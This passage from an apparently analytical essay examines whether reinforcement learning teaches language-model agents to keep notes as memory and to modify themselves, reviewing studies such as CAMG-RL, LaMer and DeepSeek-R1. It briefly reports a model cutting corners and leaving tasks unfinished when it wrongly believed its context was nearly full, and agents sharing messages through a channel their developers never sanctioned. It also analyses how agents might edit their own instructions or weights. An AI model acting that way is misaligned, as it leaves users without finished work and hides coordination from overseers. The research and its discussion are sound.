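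His calculation treats the answer as a single token, which makes reinforcement learning look more efficient than it is. An episode may run to 100,000 tokens and end with only a right-or-wrong verdict, which provides at most one bit of information. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that in pretraining each token reveals at most about 16 bits, or about 11 once the model knows how common each token is. At 11 bits per token, 100,000 tokens of text could reveal up to 1.1 million bits. The real amount is smaller because a partly trained model already predicts many tokens well, but the gap is still very large.

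The origin of in-context learning is a poor guide to the origin of memory, mainly because in-context learning developed with feedback at every token, while a note may be 20 tokens out of 100,000 that share a single reward.

Patel mentions a famous case in which reinforcement learning produced a new strategy, Move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. AlphaGo trained by playing against itself, which kept its pass rate near 50% because its opponent was equally strong. Linked sessions have no such opponent, but developers can imitate the effect by starting with tasks where notes often help and making them harder as the agent improves, much as Yan and colleagues gradually lengthened their tasks.

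### Why a few bits can be enough

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why reinforcement learning works so well on language models when reward carries so little information. It notes that strong gains often appear within as few as ten training steps. It proposes that all the information in the reward concerns success at the task, whereas most of the information in pretraining concerns incidental details of the text. As evidence, it points out that training a model to predict its own successful attempts, which gives feedback on every token, works less well than a policy gradient. The essay describes itself as speculative and reports no experiments of its own.

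Its argument also depends on the model already being capable before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can make a change that takes few bits, but it couldn't teach a model language from scratch. In the note example, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 episodes is about ten bits away from certainty, because $-\log_2 0.001 \approx 10$. A blank network trying to find one particular note among the $10^{94}$ possible twenty-token notes would be about 312 bits away. At 0.011 bits per attempt, ten bits take about 900 attempts, close to the 1,000 the agent needs on average for its first success. The blank network would learn practically nothing from any feasible number of attempts.

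Whether premise 4 holds therefore depends largely on what the model does before reinforcement learning begins. According to the essay, ordinary web text contains too few examples of agents at work, so developers add mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on material that resembles the behaviour they want. This raises the pass rate and leaves less for the model to learn during reinforcement learning. Mid-training on records of long software projects would probably make note-writing more common, since people and agents on such projects keep logs. But if developers choose those records because they contain good notes, they have demonstrated the behaviour, and the result is degree 1.

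### Self-checking in DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case of a language model apparently finding a behaviour through reward is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes training it directly from a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The researchers prompted the model to reason and then answer. They rewarded it for correct answers and correct formatting, and put no other constraint on its reasoning.

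Average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Partway through training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step, and in one solution it wrote that it had reached an "aha moment". Guo and colleagues had given the model a space for reasoning and let the reward determine how it used that space, which corresponds to degree 2.

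R1-Zero may not have discovered self-checking during reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model that R1-Zero started from, and found that it already wrote things like "wait" and "Aha!" and went back over its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its responses with self-checking weren't necessarily more accurate than those without it.

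Liu and colleagues also found that a flaw in GRPO may account for some of the extra length. The algorithm divides the credit for each response by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones whether or not the extra text helps. If an agent's notes grew longer during training, developers would need to rule out a similar cause before concluding that the agent had learned the value of memory.

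*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces where "wait" comes from. It examines 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from pretrained models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish every stage of its training, the rate was 0.04 after the first stage and 4.03 after mid-training, which included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning later raised it from 4.9 to 12.4.

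Reinforcement learning can also remove such a habit. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model didn't write the word once in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. A model that writes notes only because it has imitated people who do could lose the habit in the same way.

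These results track only the use of the word "wait", and a model can check its work without writing it. In the one exception among the 18 runs, the pretrained model used the word once in 434,190 tokens, and reinforcement learning raised the rate more than a hundredfold, mostly in sentences that began a self-correction. Kou and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data had left the habit dormant in the model. Either way, reinforcement learning can sometimes pick up a behaviour that is almost too rare to observe.

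### Sharpening or creating

The broader dispute is whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the most influential case for the second view. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability $p$ on each attempt, the expected value is

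$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 1%, pass@1 is 1% but pass@256 is about 92%. Pass@$k$ with a large $k$ therefore shows whether a model can solve a problem at all, while pass@1 shows how reliably it does so.

Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their pretrained versions at small $k$, but the pretrained versions overtook them as $k$ grew. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The pretrained models could also solve almost every problem that their trained versions could. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve.

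Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the answers to the hardest solvable questions in one school-level set. The pretrained model had answered 25 of them correctly, and for 24 of those, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by guesswork is nearly impossible.

This is less of a problem for memory than it first appears. A chain that occurs once in 1,000 episodes has a pass@1,024 of about 64%, so under Yue and colleagues' measure it would mostly count as something the pretrained model can already do. But in everyday use, nobody would say that model keeps notes. If reinforcement learning made the chain routine, it would only have sharpened an existing ability, but people who forecast AI progress would still see an agent with a working memory it didn't have before.

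Several later papers dispute Yue and colleagues' conclusion. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), pass@256 can fall even when a model gains new abilities, because too much training on easier problems makes its attempts less varied. The paper found that reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve some problems that the pretrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training on only the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the pretrained model's level. Still, a problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256, so some of these abilities may have been rare rather than absent in the pretrained model.

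Another reply is that researchers have stopped training too early. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a test of 30 problems with 64 attempts at each. The pretrained model solved 20 and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer run. The paper acknowledges that it did not test ProRL, a line of work that uses more training steps and a wider variety of tasks and makes stronger claims about new abilities. Thirty problems are also too few to settle whether reinforcement learning can produce such abilities in general.

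Researchers have also looked for new abilities inside the networks. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes which outputs a model tends to produce but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. However, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no detectable connection with reasoning early in training and a significant one by the end. Both could be right, because the findings rest on different measurements.

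### Known steps in a new combination

A model that can write and read files might still never use the two skills together for a purpose. The most relevant part of the dispute for memory is therefore composition, the combining of skills a model already has. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Yuan and colleagues first taught models individual functions, such as $f$ and $g$, without showing them the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and they could transfer this skill to new settings.

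Qu tested how far this goes with three small language models and two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each, and the model got a reward only if every step was correct.

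After learning F and G separately, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none of them solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Qu then gave all three the same reinforcement learning. Two stayed at zero, while the third, a version of Google's Gemma, reached 48%.

The training logs show why the results differed. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. Its successes may therefore have been as rare as one in about 21,000 attempts, much rarer than the chain in the note example, but reinforcement learning could still build on them. The two models that failed also improved once they had some successes to learn from. After training on 100 examples of combined operations, one went from 6% to 45% with reinforcement learning, and the other from 5% to 31%.

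This experiment gives premise 4 conditional support. The models needed more than both halves of a skill to learn it, but a very small number of complete successes was enough. The experiment also suggests that testing a model beforehand may not reveal what it will learn. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma's test results looked just like those of the models that went on to learn nothing. A developer could similarly look for note-taking in a few thousand trial episodes, find none, and still end up with an agent that takes notes. However, the models and the task were very simple, and each attempt took little compute.

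Qu argues that we can't say whether reinforcement learning creates abilities until we specify what the model can already do. Most of the evidence fits this view. Outcome rewards can make a rare success routine, but they do nothing for a model that never succeeds. Researchers still disagree about how rare successes can be for outcome rewards to work, and about how far training for longer can extend what a model can do.

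*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning can help create abilities when combined with search, interaction or new information. Yue and colleagues likewise mention the lack of multi-turn interaction as a possible reason for their results. Solving a maths problem in one go gives a model no new information, whereas a software agent sees error messages, test results and whatever earlier sessions left in the folder. It might come across an old log while looking for something else and do better because of it. The maths results may therefore underestimate what agents can find.

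### Tasks that cannot be replayed

A success rate of one in 1,000 is only useful if a developer can run thousands of attempts. In his 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check, meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. A thousand coding agents can each get their own copy of the same project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why progress has been slower in computer use than in coding, even though the outcomes of computer use are easy to verify.

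Feedback on a new business, a court case or an election campaign may take months or years, and nobody can repeat the same situation a thousand times with small changes to see which action mattered.

Suppose an episode takes a week because the agent has to wait for people to respond. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the agent needs about 19 years of combined working time to reach its first success. Running a thousand copies of the environment in parallel would cut this to a week, but most real companies can't be copied. Even with unlimited copies, the updates have to happen one after another, since each batch of attempts should come from the current version of the model. Qu's experiment used 150 updates, which would take almost three years at a week each. Developers could save time by learning from attempts that older versions of the model had started, but according to *How Can LLM RL Work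 Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, reinforcement learning on language models is very sensitive to outdated data.

However, a task with many sessions does not have to take weeks. An agent working quickly on a copied software project might go through ten sessions in an afternoon, and developers can create more sessions by clearing the context earlier. Agents could therefore learn the basic habit of writing and rereading notes entirely from replayable work. They would find it much harder to learn from such work which details of a customer conversation will matter six months later.

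AI companies are betting that skills learned on replayable tasks will carry over to other tasks. Patel is doubtful. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told him in an interview that models may get worse when they work with contexts longer than those they trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. A notes file might reduce the problem with long contexts by letting an agent keep each context short.

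The range of replayable tasks is also likely to grow. Developers already build imitations of applications such as Gmail and Slack for training, and Patel expects rapid progress in computer use once AI systems can write accurate copies of such applications. If developers don't reset the mailboxes in these copies between sessions, agents could learn to use them as memory, which would be a case of degree 3.

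## Notes and files as memory in language-model agents

Coding agents routinely create, search and edit files, so a folder that persists between sessions is a likely place for them to develop a memory. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese online retailer JD.com tested whether rewarding a language model for finishing tasks would teach it to use such a folder. They call their method CAMG-RL.

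### Four tasks and a folder

The agent had a shell, which is a program that runs typed commands, and a private folder that stayed in place when the system cleared its context. It trained on four kinds of task at once:

- In Shop, it makes six purchases in a row for one customer, and a wrong purchase ends the episode.
- In Coding, it repairs a bug in an open-source program, and hidden tests check the repair.
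- In DeepResearch, it answers a question by searching a fixed collection of web pages, and another language model judges the answer.
- In AutoResearch, it trains a machine-learning model on supplied data and submits predictions for scoring.

Shop depends most directly on memory. In one episode, the customer first chooses a black phone case over a grey one. Three purchases later, she asks the agent to choose a curtain colour based on her earlier choices. By then the system has cleared the context three times. Luo and colleagues built the episodes in pairs with the same later requests but different right answers, so the agent can't infer the colour from the request alone.

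The system clears the context after each purchase in Shop, and in the other tasks when the context is nearly full. Each time, the same steps follow:

1. The system tells the agent to use its next action to write a file called CONTINUATION.md, of at most 8,192 bytes, and shows it what the command should look like.
2. Once the agent has written something to that file, the system clears the context. It leaves the task instructions and a line that gives the file's location.
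3. The agent has to open the file itself, because the system doesn't copy the contents into the new context.

The agent can also keep other files in the folder, but it doesn't have to. In terms of the earlier code example, the system makes $p$, the probability of writing, close to 1 for the continuation note, but leaves $q$, the probability of reading, to the agent. For any other note, the agent determines both.

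Writing to the folder counts as an action like any other. Before some rescaling, training credits the agent's response at step $t$ with

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k - V(h_t),$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $V(h_t)$ is a learned estimate of the reward still to come, given what is in the context. Later rewards carry no discount, so a note from step 9 gets credit for a right answer at step 23. These are linked sessions with a summed return, the one regime in the earlier comparison that can favour writing notes.

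### What the agent learned

Luo and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it for 12,800 episodes. They compared it with the same model before training and with two other ways of teaching memory. One is learned compaction, which trains the agent to summarise its own history when the context fills up, much as Cursor does with Composer. The other is AgeMem, which gives the agent six dedicated memory tools, including ones for storing and retrieving an entry. All three trained agents had the same starting model, tasks, task rewards and number of episodes. Their success rates on new tasks, in per cent, were:

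| Method | Shop | Coding | DeepResearch | AutoResearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 11.6 | 10.9 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 17.4 |
| AgeMem | 16.7 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 25.3 |
| Learned compaction | 97.5 | 19.5 | 50.8 | 24.2 | 48.0 |
| CAMG-RL | 97.1 | 26.6 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 54.4 |

CAMG-RL's lead over learned compaction seems real. When Luo and colleagues trained each method five times, CAMG-RL averaged 55.3% and compaction 47.1%, with standard deviations of about 3 points. But most of the lead comes from Coding and AutoResearch. The two methods were nearly equal on Shop, the task that most needs memory.

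Much of the rise from 17.4% to 54.4% also came from practising the tasks rather than from memory. The AgeMem agent hardly ever used its memory tools during training, yet it tied with CAMG-RL on Coding. In AutoResearch, the system cleared the context only 0.38 times per episode on average, so the agent kept its full context in at least 62% of episodes. When Luo and colleagues attached Mem0, a ready-made external memory, to the untrained model, its average rose only from 17.4% to 19.7%.

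Tampering with the files gives better evidence about memory. Luo and colleagues took episodes in which the trained agent had saved something and copied each one when the system first cleared the context. In some copies they emptied the agent's files, and in others they replaced their contents with notes from a different task of the same kind. Emptying the files lowered success by 14.1 points on average, and by 29.4 points in Shop. The wrong notes lowered it by 11.5 points on average. The agent's later success therefore depended on what it had written. The test doesn't separate the effect of the compulsory note from that of the optional ones, since it changed both.

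They also ran a version of the training in which responses that accessed the memory folder earned rewards as usual but didn't contribute to the updates of the agent's weights. In the code example, this amounts to deleting the pushes on writing and reading. Average success was only 21.1%, barely above the untrained model's. So the agent didn't become good at using the folder merely as a side effect of getting better at the tasks. Again, though, this change also affected the compulsory note.

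The optional files seem to help beyond what the continuation note provides. An agent trained with the note as its only memory file averaged 41.8%, 12.6 points below the full method and also below learned compaction.

To measure voluntary memory, Luo and colleagues counted complete chains, in which the agent saves something beyond the compulsory note, later retrieves it, and uses a saved fact in the task. These occurred in 8.0% of episodes in the first quarter of training and 20.9% in the last. Each update used 64 episodes, so it contained about five complete chains early in training and about thirteen near the end. That is far more than the few successes Qu's Gemma model had to learn from, so the experiment can't show how training would go if chains were very rare at first.

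### Familiar files and unfamiliar tools

The AgeMem agent had no early successes to reinforce its use of memory tools. During training, it tried to use them in 53 of 261,941 responses and never completed a chain. CAMG-RL's agent tried some memory operation in roughly a fifth to a third of its responses.

Luo and colleagues explain the difference by what the model found natural before training. They measured this as surprisal, the average negative log-probability that the untrained model gives to the tokens of an action. For an action with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ after a context $h$, it is

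$$s = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln \pi_0(y_j \mid h, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the untrained model. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For four purposes, the surprisals per token were:

| Purpose | File command | AgeMem tool |
|---|---|---|
| Store | 1.193 | 1.398 |
| Retrieve | 0.076 | 0.474 |
| Revise | 0.252 | 0.272 |
| Remove | 0.272 | 0.334 |

Small differences in surprisal per token compound over a whole command. The untrained model would write a specific twenty-token command for retrieving a note with probability $e^{-20 \times 0.076}$, or about 22%. At the AgeMem tool's surprisal per token, the probability would be $e^{-20 \times 0.474}$, or about 1 in 13,000.

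The unfamiliar tool names explain only part of the gap, and the model seems to give the file operation itself a higher probability. When Luo and colleagues gave the shell tool a made-up name, the surprisals changed by at most 0.013. When they rewrote the AgeMem calls in the model's usual function-calling format, the gap for storing shrank by only a fifth, and the gap for retrieving grew.

Surprisal probably isn't the whole explanation, because the two interfaces differ very little for revising an entry. The agent's immediate problem was writing valid calls. The system couldn't read 49 of its 53 attempts because of errors, and only one ran. An attempt therefore used up one of a limited number of actions and brought no benefit. This is the case $q = 0$ in the code example, where the push on writing is $-c$. Attempts did become rarer, falling from 45 in the first quarter of training to 6, 1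 and 1 in the next three.

This comparison also favours files for a reason unrelated to pretraining. CAMG-RL's system regularly prompted the agent to write to its memory folder and showed it how, which gave it practice for writing other notes there. Luo and colleagues reduced this worry with a further experiment, in which they kept the rest of the system but made the agent edit files through a single unfamiliar tool, apply_patch. The system couldn't read 11.7% of the trained agent's responses, average success fell to 48.6%, and chains reached only 15.6% of episodes. The unfamiliar tool slowed the development of memory but didn't prevent it.

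Developers can make up for a model's unfamiliarity with tools by rewarding their use. AgeMem's original training method uses a three-stage curriculum and rewards memory use as well as task performance. When Luo and colleagues trained their model that way, 14.1% of episodes contained a complete chain and average success was 38.7%. Rewarding the behaviour (degree 1) therefore produced memory with the same six tools for which task reward alone (degree 2) had produced none.

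### How planned the memory was

CAMG-RL's compulsory note is close to degree 1. The system prompts for the note, shows the command format and doesn't clear the context until it exists. Two of the tasks also penalise a failed attempt to write it, by 0.1 in Coding and by 0.02 in DeepResearch, where a correct answer earns 1.

The optional notes are degree 2. Luo and colleagues supplied the folder so that the agent could use it as memory, but they didn't reward notes or use a special method to assign credit to them, as Yan and colleagues did in Memory-R2. The folder also disappears when the episode ends, so the results only cover memory that lasts for one task or one series of purchases. They don't show whether an agent would build up notes over months of work for different users.

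One AutoResearch episode comes closer to degree 3. After the agent had spent thirteen actions on a program that kept failing, the system asked it for the continuation note. The agent copied the sample command without filling it in, so the note contained only placeholders such as "OBJECTIVE". In the new context, the agent opened the note, found nothing useful and listed the files in its working directory. It found its unfinished program there, noticed that the program used the same data for training and testing, and fixed it. The unfinished program served as the agent's memory, much as the trails that agents left did in the grid worlds of Martin and colleagues.

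The Coding results show that an agent can take notes reliably and still fail at its task. In the test, 94 of 128 episodes ran long enough for the system to clear the context. The agent wrote and reread its continuation note in all 94, but fixed the bug in only 12. It fixed the bug in 22 of the 34 shorter episodes. Long episodes tend to involve harder bugs, so this difference doesn't show that clearing the context caused the failures.

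### Reflections between attempts

LaMer, a method from Jiang and colleagues, gives the agent even less choice about memory. It always requests the reflection and always puts it into the next context. Training shapes only what the reflection contains, by crediting it with the reward of the next attempt.

Their most informative scores are those for each number of attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts, for LaMer and for the best ordinary reinforcement learning method they tested:

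| Task | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Web shop | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

By these scores, LaMer's final advantage was 19 points on Minesweeper and 14 on the web shop, although the paper's abstract swaps the two figures. LaMer's agent improved a lot with extra attempts, while the ordinary agent barely improved. On the first attempt, LaMer's agent scored 8 points lower than the ordinary agent on Minesweeper and 6 points lower on the web shop. It seems to have given up some early success to gather information, as Wang and colleagues' agent did when it pulled the eleventh lever.

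A model of this size gained very little from writing reflections before it was trained to write and use them. On Sokoban, the untrained model solved 12.9% of puzzles within three attempts when it retried without reflections, and 12.1% when it wrote reflections between attempts. On the other two tasks, reflections raised its score by about one point.

Jiang and colleagues also varied what the agent could see of its earlier attempts. With only the full record, it solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles, 69.5% of Minesweeper boards and 89.3% of shopping tasks. With only its reflections, it solved 56.4%, 80.5% and 92.8%. Seeing both was no better than seeing reflections alone, and on Minesweeper it was 6 points worse. This agrees with Fang and Rajan's work, which suggested that conclusions are more useful to pass on than a raw record of events.

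The best discount factor between attempts, which sets how much later attempts count, was 0.6 for Sokoban and the web shop and 0.9 for Minesweeper. Training took about twice as long as ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, because each attempt had to wait for the one before it. Developers who don't care about memory therefore have a practical reason to keep attempts separate.

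### Tasks that can be solved from scratch

LaMer's agent repeats a single task until it succeeds, but an agent at work moves on to different tasks in the same environment. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) trained models for that situation. Their agent alternates between solving a task and updating a "hint", text about the environment that the system adds to the prompt for the next task.

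They point out that if an agent can earn the maximum reward on every task from scratch, training on linked tasks may turn into ordinary training on one task at a time. The agent then gains nothing by keeping a hint. To avoid this, they wanted environments that hide something the agent needs and can't know in advance.

The simplest example is a variant of FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes. In the variant, the agent chooses between A, B, C and D instead of up, down, left and right, and each new environment randomly assigns the letters to the directions. If holes surround the starting square on three sides, an agent that doesn't know the assignment has a 75% chance of falling into one on its first step. An agent that works out the assignment in one task can write it down for later tasks.

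Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on sequences of four such tasks. The success rate rose from 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The gap between the two grew from 10 to 31 percentage points as the agent got better at finding out the assignment, recording it and using the record.

The earlier formula for the value of a note shows why the hidden assignment matters. Let $s$ be the success rate without a note and $w$ the rate with one, and suppose for simplicity that a note from the first of $K$ tasks helps equally in all the later ones. With the cost $c$ as before, the note changes the total reward by

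$$\Delta = (K-1)(w - s) - c.$$

With four tasks, a penalty of 0.05 and the trained rates of 45% and 76%, a note adds $3 \times 0.31 - 0.05 = 0.88$. In the ordinary game, where the agent knows what its moves do, practice could raise $s$ to, say, 98%. Even a perfect note would then add only $3 \times 0.02 - 0.05 = 0.01$. The incentive almost disappears even though the memory channel and the way rewards are summed stay the same.

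An agent has less reason to keep notes if it can find out what it needs again in each session. This is different from memorisation, where the weights come to contain the information a note would hold. Many coding tasks are probably like this, because the bug report and the code are both available in every session. Finding things out again takes time, however, so notes can still be worthwhile if the agent can take few actions or if the reward depends on speed. The incentive is much stronger for customers' unwritten preferences and the results of slow experiments, which an agent can't recover by rereading the code.

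In another of Chen and colleagues' environments, a simulated computer terminal, the tasks in a sequence happened to have little to do with one another, and the trained agent did no better on the later ones than on the first. Linking tasks into one long episode is therefore not enough for premise 3. What an agent learns in one session must also be useful in the next and hard to get in any other way.

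Notes can even hurt performance at first. In one navigation task, the agent had to find low-cost paths across a grid while learning the grid's costs. Before training, the larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, did worse on later tasks, when its prompt contained the costs it had seen and its own hint, than on the first task ($w < s$). Training corrected this, but the system always put the hint into the prompt, so the agent had to learn to cope with it. If reading the hint had been optional, the agent might have learned from reward to stop reading hints before they became good enough to help.

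Credit assignment again made a difference. In early experiments on the FrozenLake variant, Chen and colleagues gave each sequence a single reward equal to the sum over its tasks, which didn't train the model effectively. They then credited each stage with the average reward of the current and later tasks, and compared that with the average for the same stage in other attempts at the same sequence. This removes noise from earlier rewards, which the stage couldn't have affected. They also note that each task brings its own reward, so feedback doesn't become sparser as the sequence gets longer. That makes a long series of small tasks a better setting for learning to take notes than one long task with a single reward at the end.

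Chen and colleagues don't expect this ability to arise by itself. They think developers need to train language models for it explicitly, and that ordinary reinforcement learning on one task at a time is poorly suited to this. In their own method, the content of the hint is degree 2, since only later rewards shape it, but they designed the step in which the agent writes it.

### Notes in deployed models

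Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that Anthropic's new commercial model "treats the file system as its memory without prompting". Cognition noticed this while adapting its coding agent, Devin, to the model. The model often wrote files such as SUMMARY.md and CHANGELOG.md, both for the user and for its own later reference, and did so more as it approached the end of its context window.

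Cognition considered removing some of its own memory management and relying on the model's notes, but performance got worse when it did. The model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and it couldn't predict which information it might need later. In some cases it used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. Cognition thought better prompts would probably improve the notes.

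The model also seemed to track how much of its context window was left, though its estimates were consistently too low. When it estimated that it was near the limit, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished. Cognition found that it behaved normally when they enabled a one-million-token window but used only 200,000 tokens.

OpenAI has also stated openly that it trains for work across contexts. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) presented a coding model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows", again through compaction. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) repeats the statement. OpenAI says that it has seen the model work on a task for more than 24 hours in internal tests. Because OpenAI trained this model to carry information across contexts, that ability can't count as unplanned. The statement doesn't specify whether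 the training used demonstrations, summed rewards or both.

In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7 was better than its predecessor at using files as memory and that it remembered important notes across long, multi-session work. This is a company's claim about its own product, but it shows that Anthropic by then saw such memory as a selling point. Developers are likely to test for behaviours they see this way and to prefer training runs that produce more of them.

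### Why "unplanned" is hard to establish

Cognition infers from Sonnet 4.5's behaviour that Anthropic trained it to store information outside its context. That may well be right, but training at degree 1, 2 or 3 could have produced the same notes. The model may also have learned to take notes without being rewarded for it, by imitating human software projects, which contain many changelogs and summaries.

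"Without prompting" doesn't rule out any of these, because it describes only what Cognition asked the model to do. The model wrote more notes near the end of its context, which suggests that its training included contexts that ran out. The notes were poor, which suggests that reward from later sessions had not shaped them much, since such reward would have penalised leaving out important details. An imitated habit, or one that developers rewarded for its appearance, would explain the poor quality better. But these are weak clues, and an early stage of degree 2 training could look much the same.

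The evidence is also likely to get harder to interpret. People now publish large amounts of agents' work, including the agents' notes to themselves, and later models will train on some of it. A new model could then take notes because older models did. As with in-context learning, only the first models to show the behaviour could be clear cases of degree 3 or 4, and their developers haven't published enough about how they trained them to show whether they are. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had shared messages and files through a channel their developers never intended, a board that nobody had sanctioned.

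Outsiders could learn much more from a model whose developers publish every stage of training, as OLMo-3's do. Researchers could count how often the model writes and rereads notes before it undergoes reinforcement learning, as Kou and colleagues counted uses of "wait". They could then train two copies on the same linked tasks, giving both an ordinary file system without asking for notes. One copy would have each session credited with its own reward and those of later sessions, and the other with only its own. If only the first copy wrote more notes after training, the credit for later rewards would be the cause. Such an experiment is feasible for small models, since Luo and colleagues' training run took less than 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

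## Self-modification, from edited instructions to edited weights

An agent that leaves notes changes what information is available to its next session. It could also change that session's instructions, the software that runs it or the network itself, as Patel's fine-tuning tool would. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-edit as a procedure by which a system modifies itself so that its future version does better at a task. This covers most of these changes, since a self-edit might update the weights, change the model's behavior at run time, or improve the scaffold, which is the program around the model that executes its commands and decides what enters its context.

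### What an agent can change, and who has to let it

These forms of self-modification differ mainly in the access they need:

| What changes | Example | Access the agent needs | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that inform | "The test server restarts at 2 a.m." | A file that survives the session and that later sessions can open | Whoever controls the disk, often the user |
| Instructions and stored skills | A rule in a file that the system loads into every prompt, or a saved script | Permission to edit that file or script library | The user or company that set up the agent |
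| The scaffold | The code that decides when to clear the context | Permission to edit and restart the agent's own software | The company that runs the software |
| The weights | A fine-tuned version of the model | Training code, suitable hardware and the right to replace the running model | Whoever hosts the model, usually its developer |

Coding agents often have the access in the first two rows. Many read standing instructions from a file in the project folder, and they can edit that file with the same commands they use for code. A developer can therefore let an agent rewrite its own instructions without deciding to, which makes these files the most likely place for self-modification at degree 3.

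Changes to the scaffold usually happen in systems designed to make them. Cheong and colleagues mention the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, the Huxley Gödel Machine, which evolve the scaffold around a language model. These systems can get better at improving themselves, but the model that proposes the improvements stays fixed.

Weights are the hardest for an agent to reach. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing its certification, and that computing time matters less. After release, a model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests and a review by people who tried to make it misbehave. Strictly, these apply only to the exact weights file that was tested, so the paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing that file. Companies that depend on such approvals have a good reason to keep agents away from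 the weights, so unplanned changes to weights seem much less likely than unplanned changes to instructions.

Weight edits aren't impossible, though. In one of Luo and colleagues' tasks, the agent trained other machine-learning models. If an agent with that skill worked on a machine that held the agent's own weights and training code, it would lack only permission to deploy the new version.

### A note that says "always check the logs first"

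An agent that ends a session by writing "always check the logs first" in its notes is in effect modifying itself, though the note takes the form of a memory. The same is true of the earlier example, the line about running the tests before every change.

Nearly every useful note changes later behaviour, so a change in behaviour can't mark the boundary. It is more useful to ask whether a later session can tell when the note has stopped applying. Say that checking the logs takes one minute and saves ten minutes in 20% of sessions. On average, the habit saves

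$$0.2 \times 10 - 1 = 1 \text{ minute per session}.$$

Then the project changes, and the logs help in only 5% of sessions, so the habit now wastes half a minute per session. An agent that reads "the logs revealed the cause of 4 of the last 20 failures" can compare this with its recent experience and stop. If it reads only the rule, it will probably carry on because it has no earlier figure to compare.

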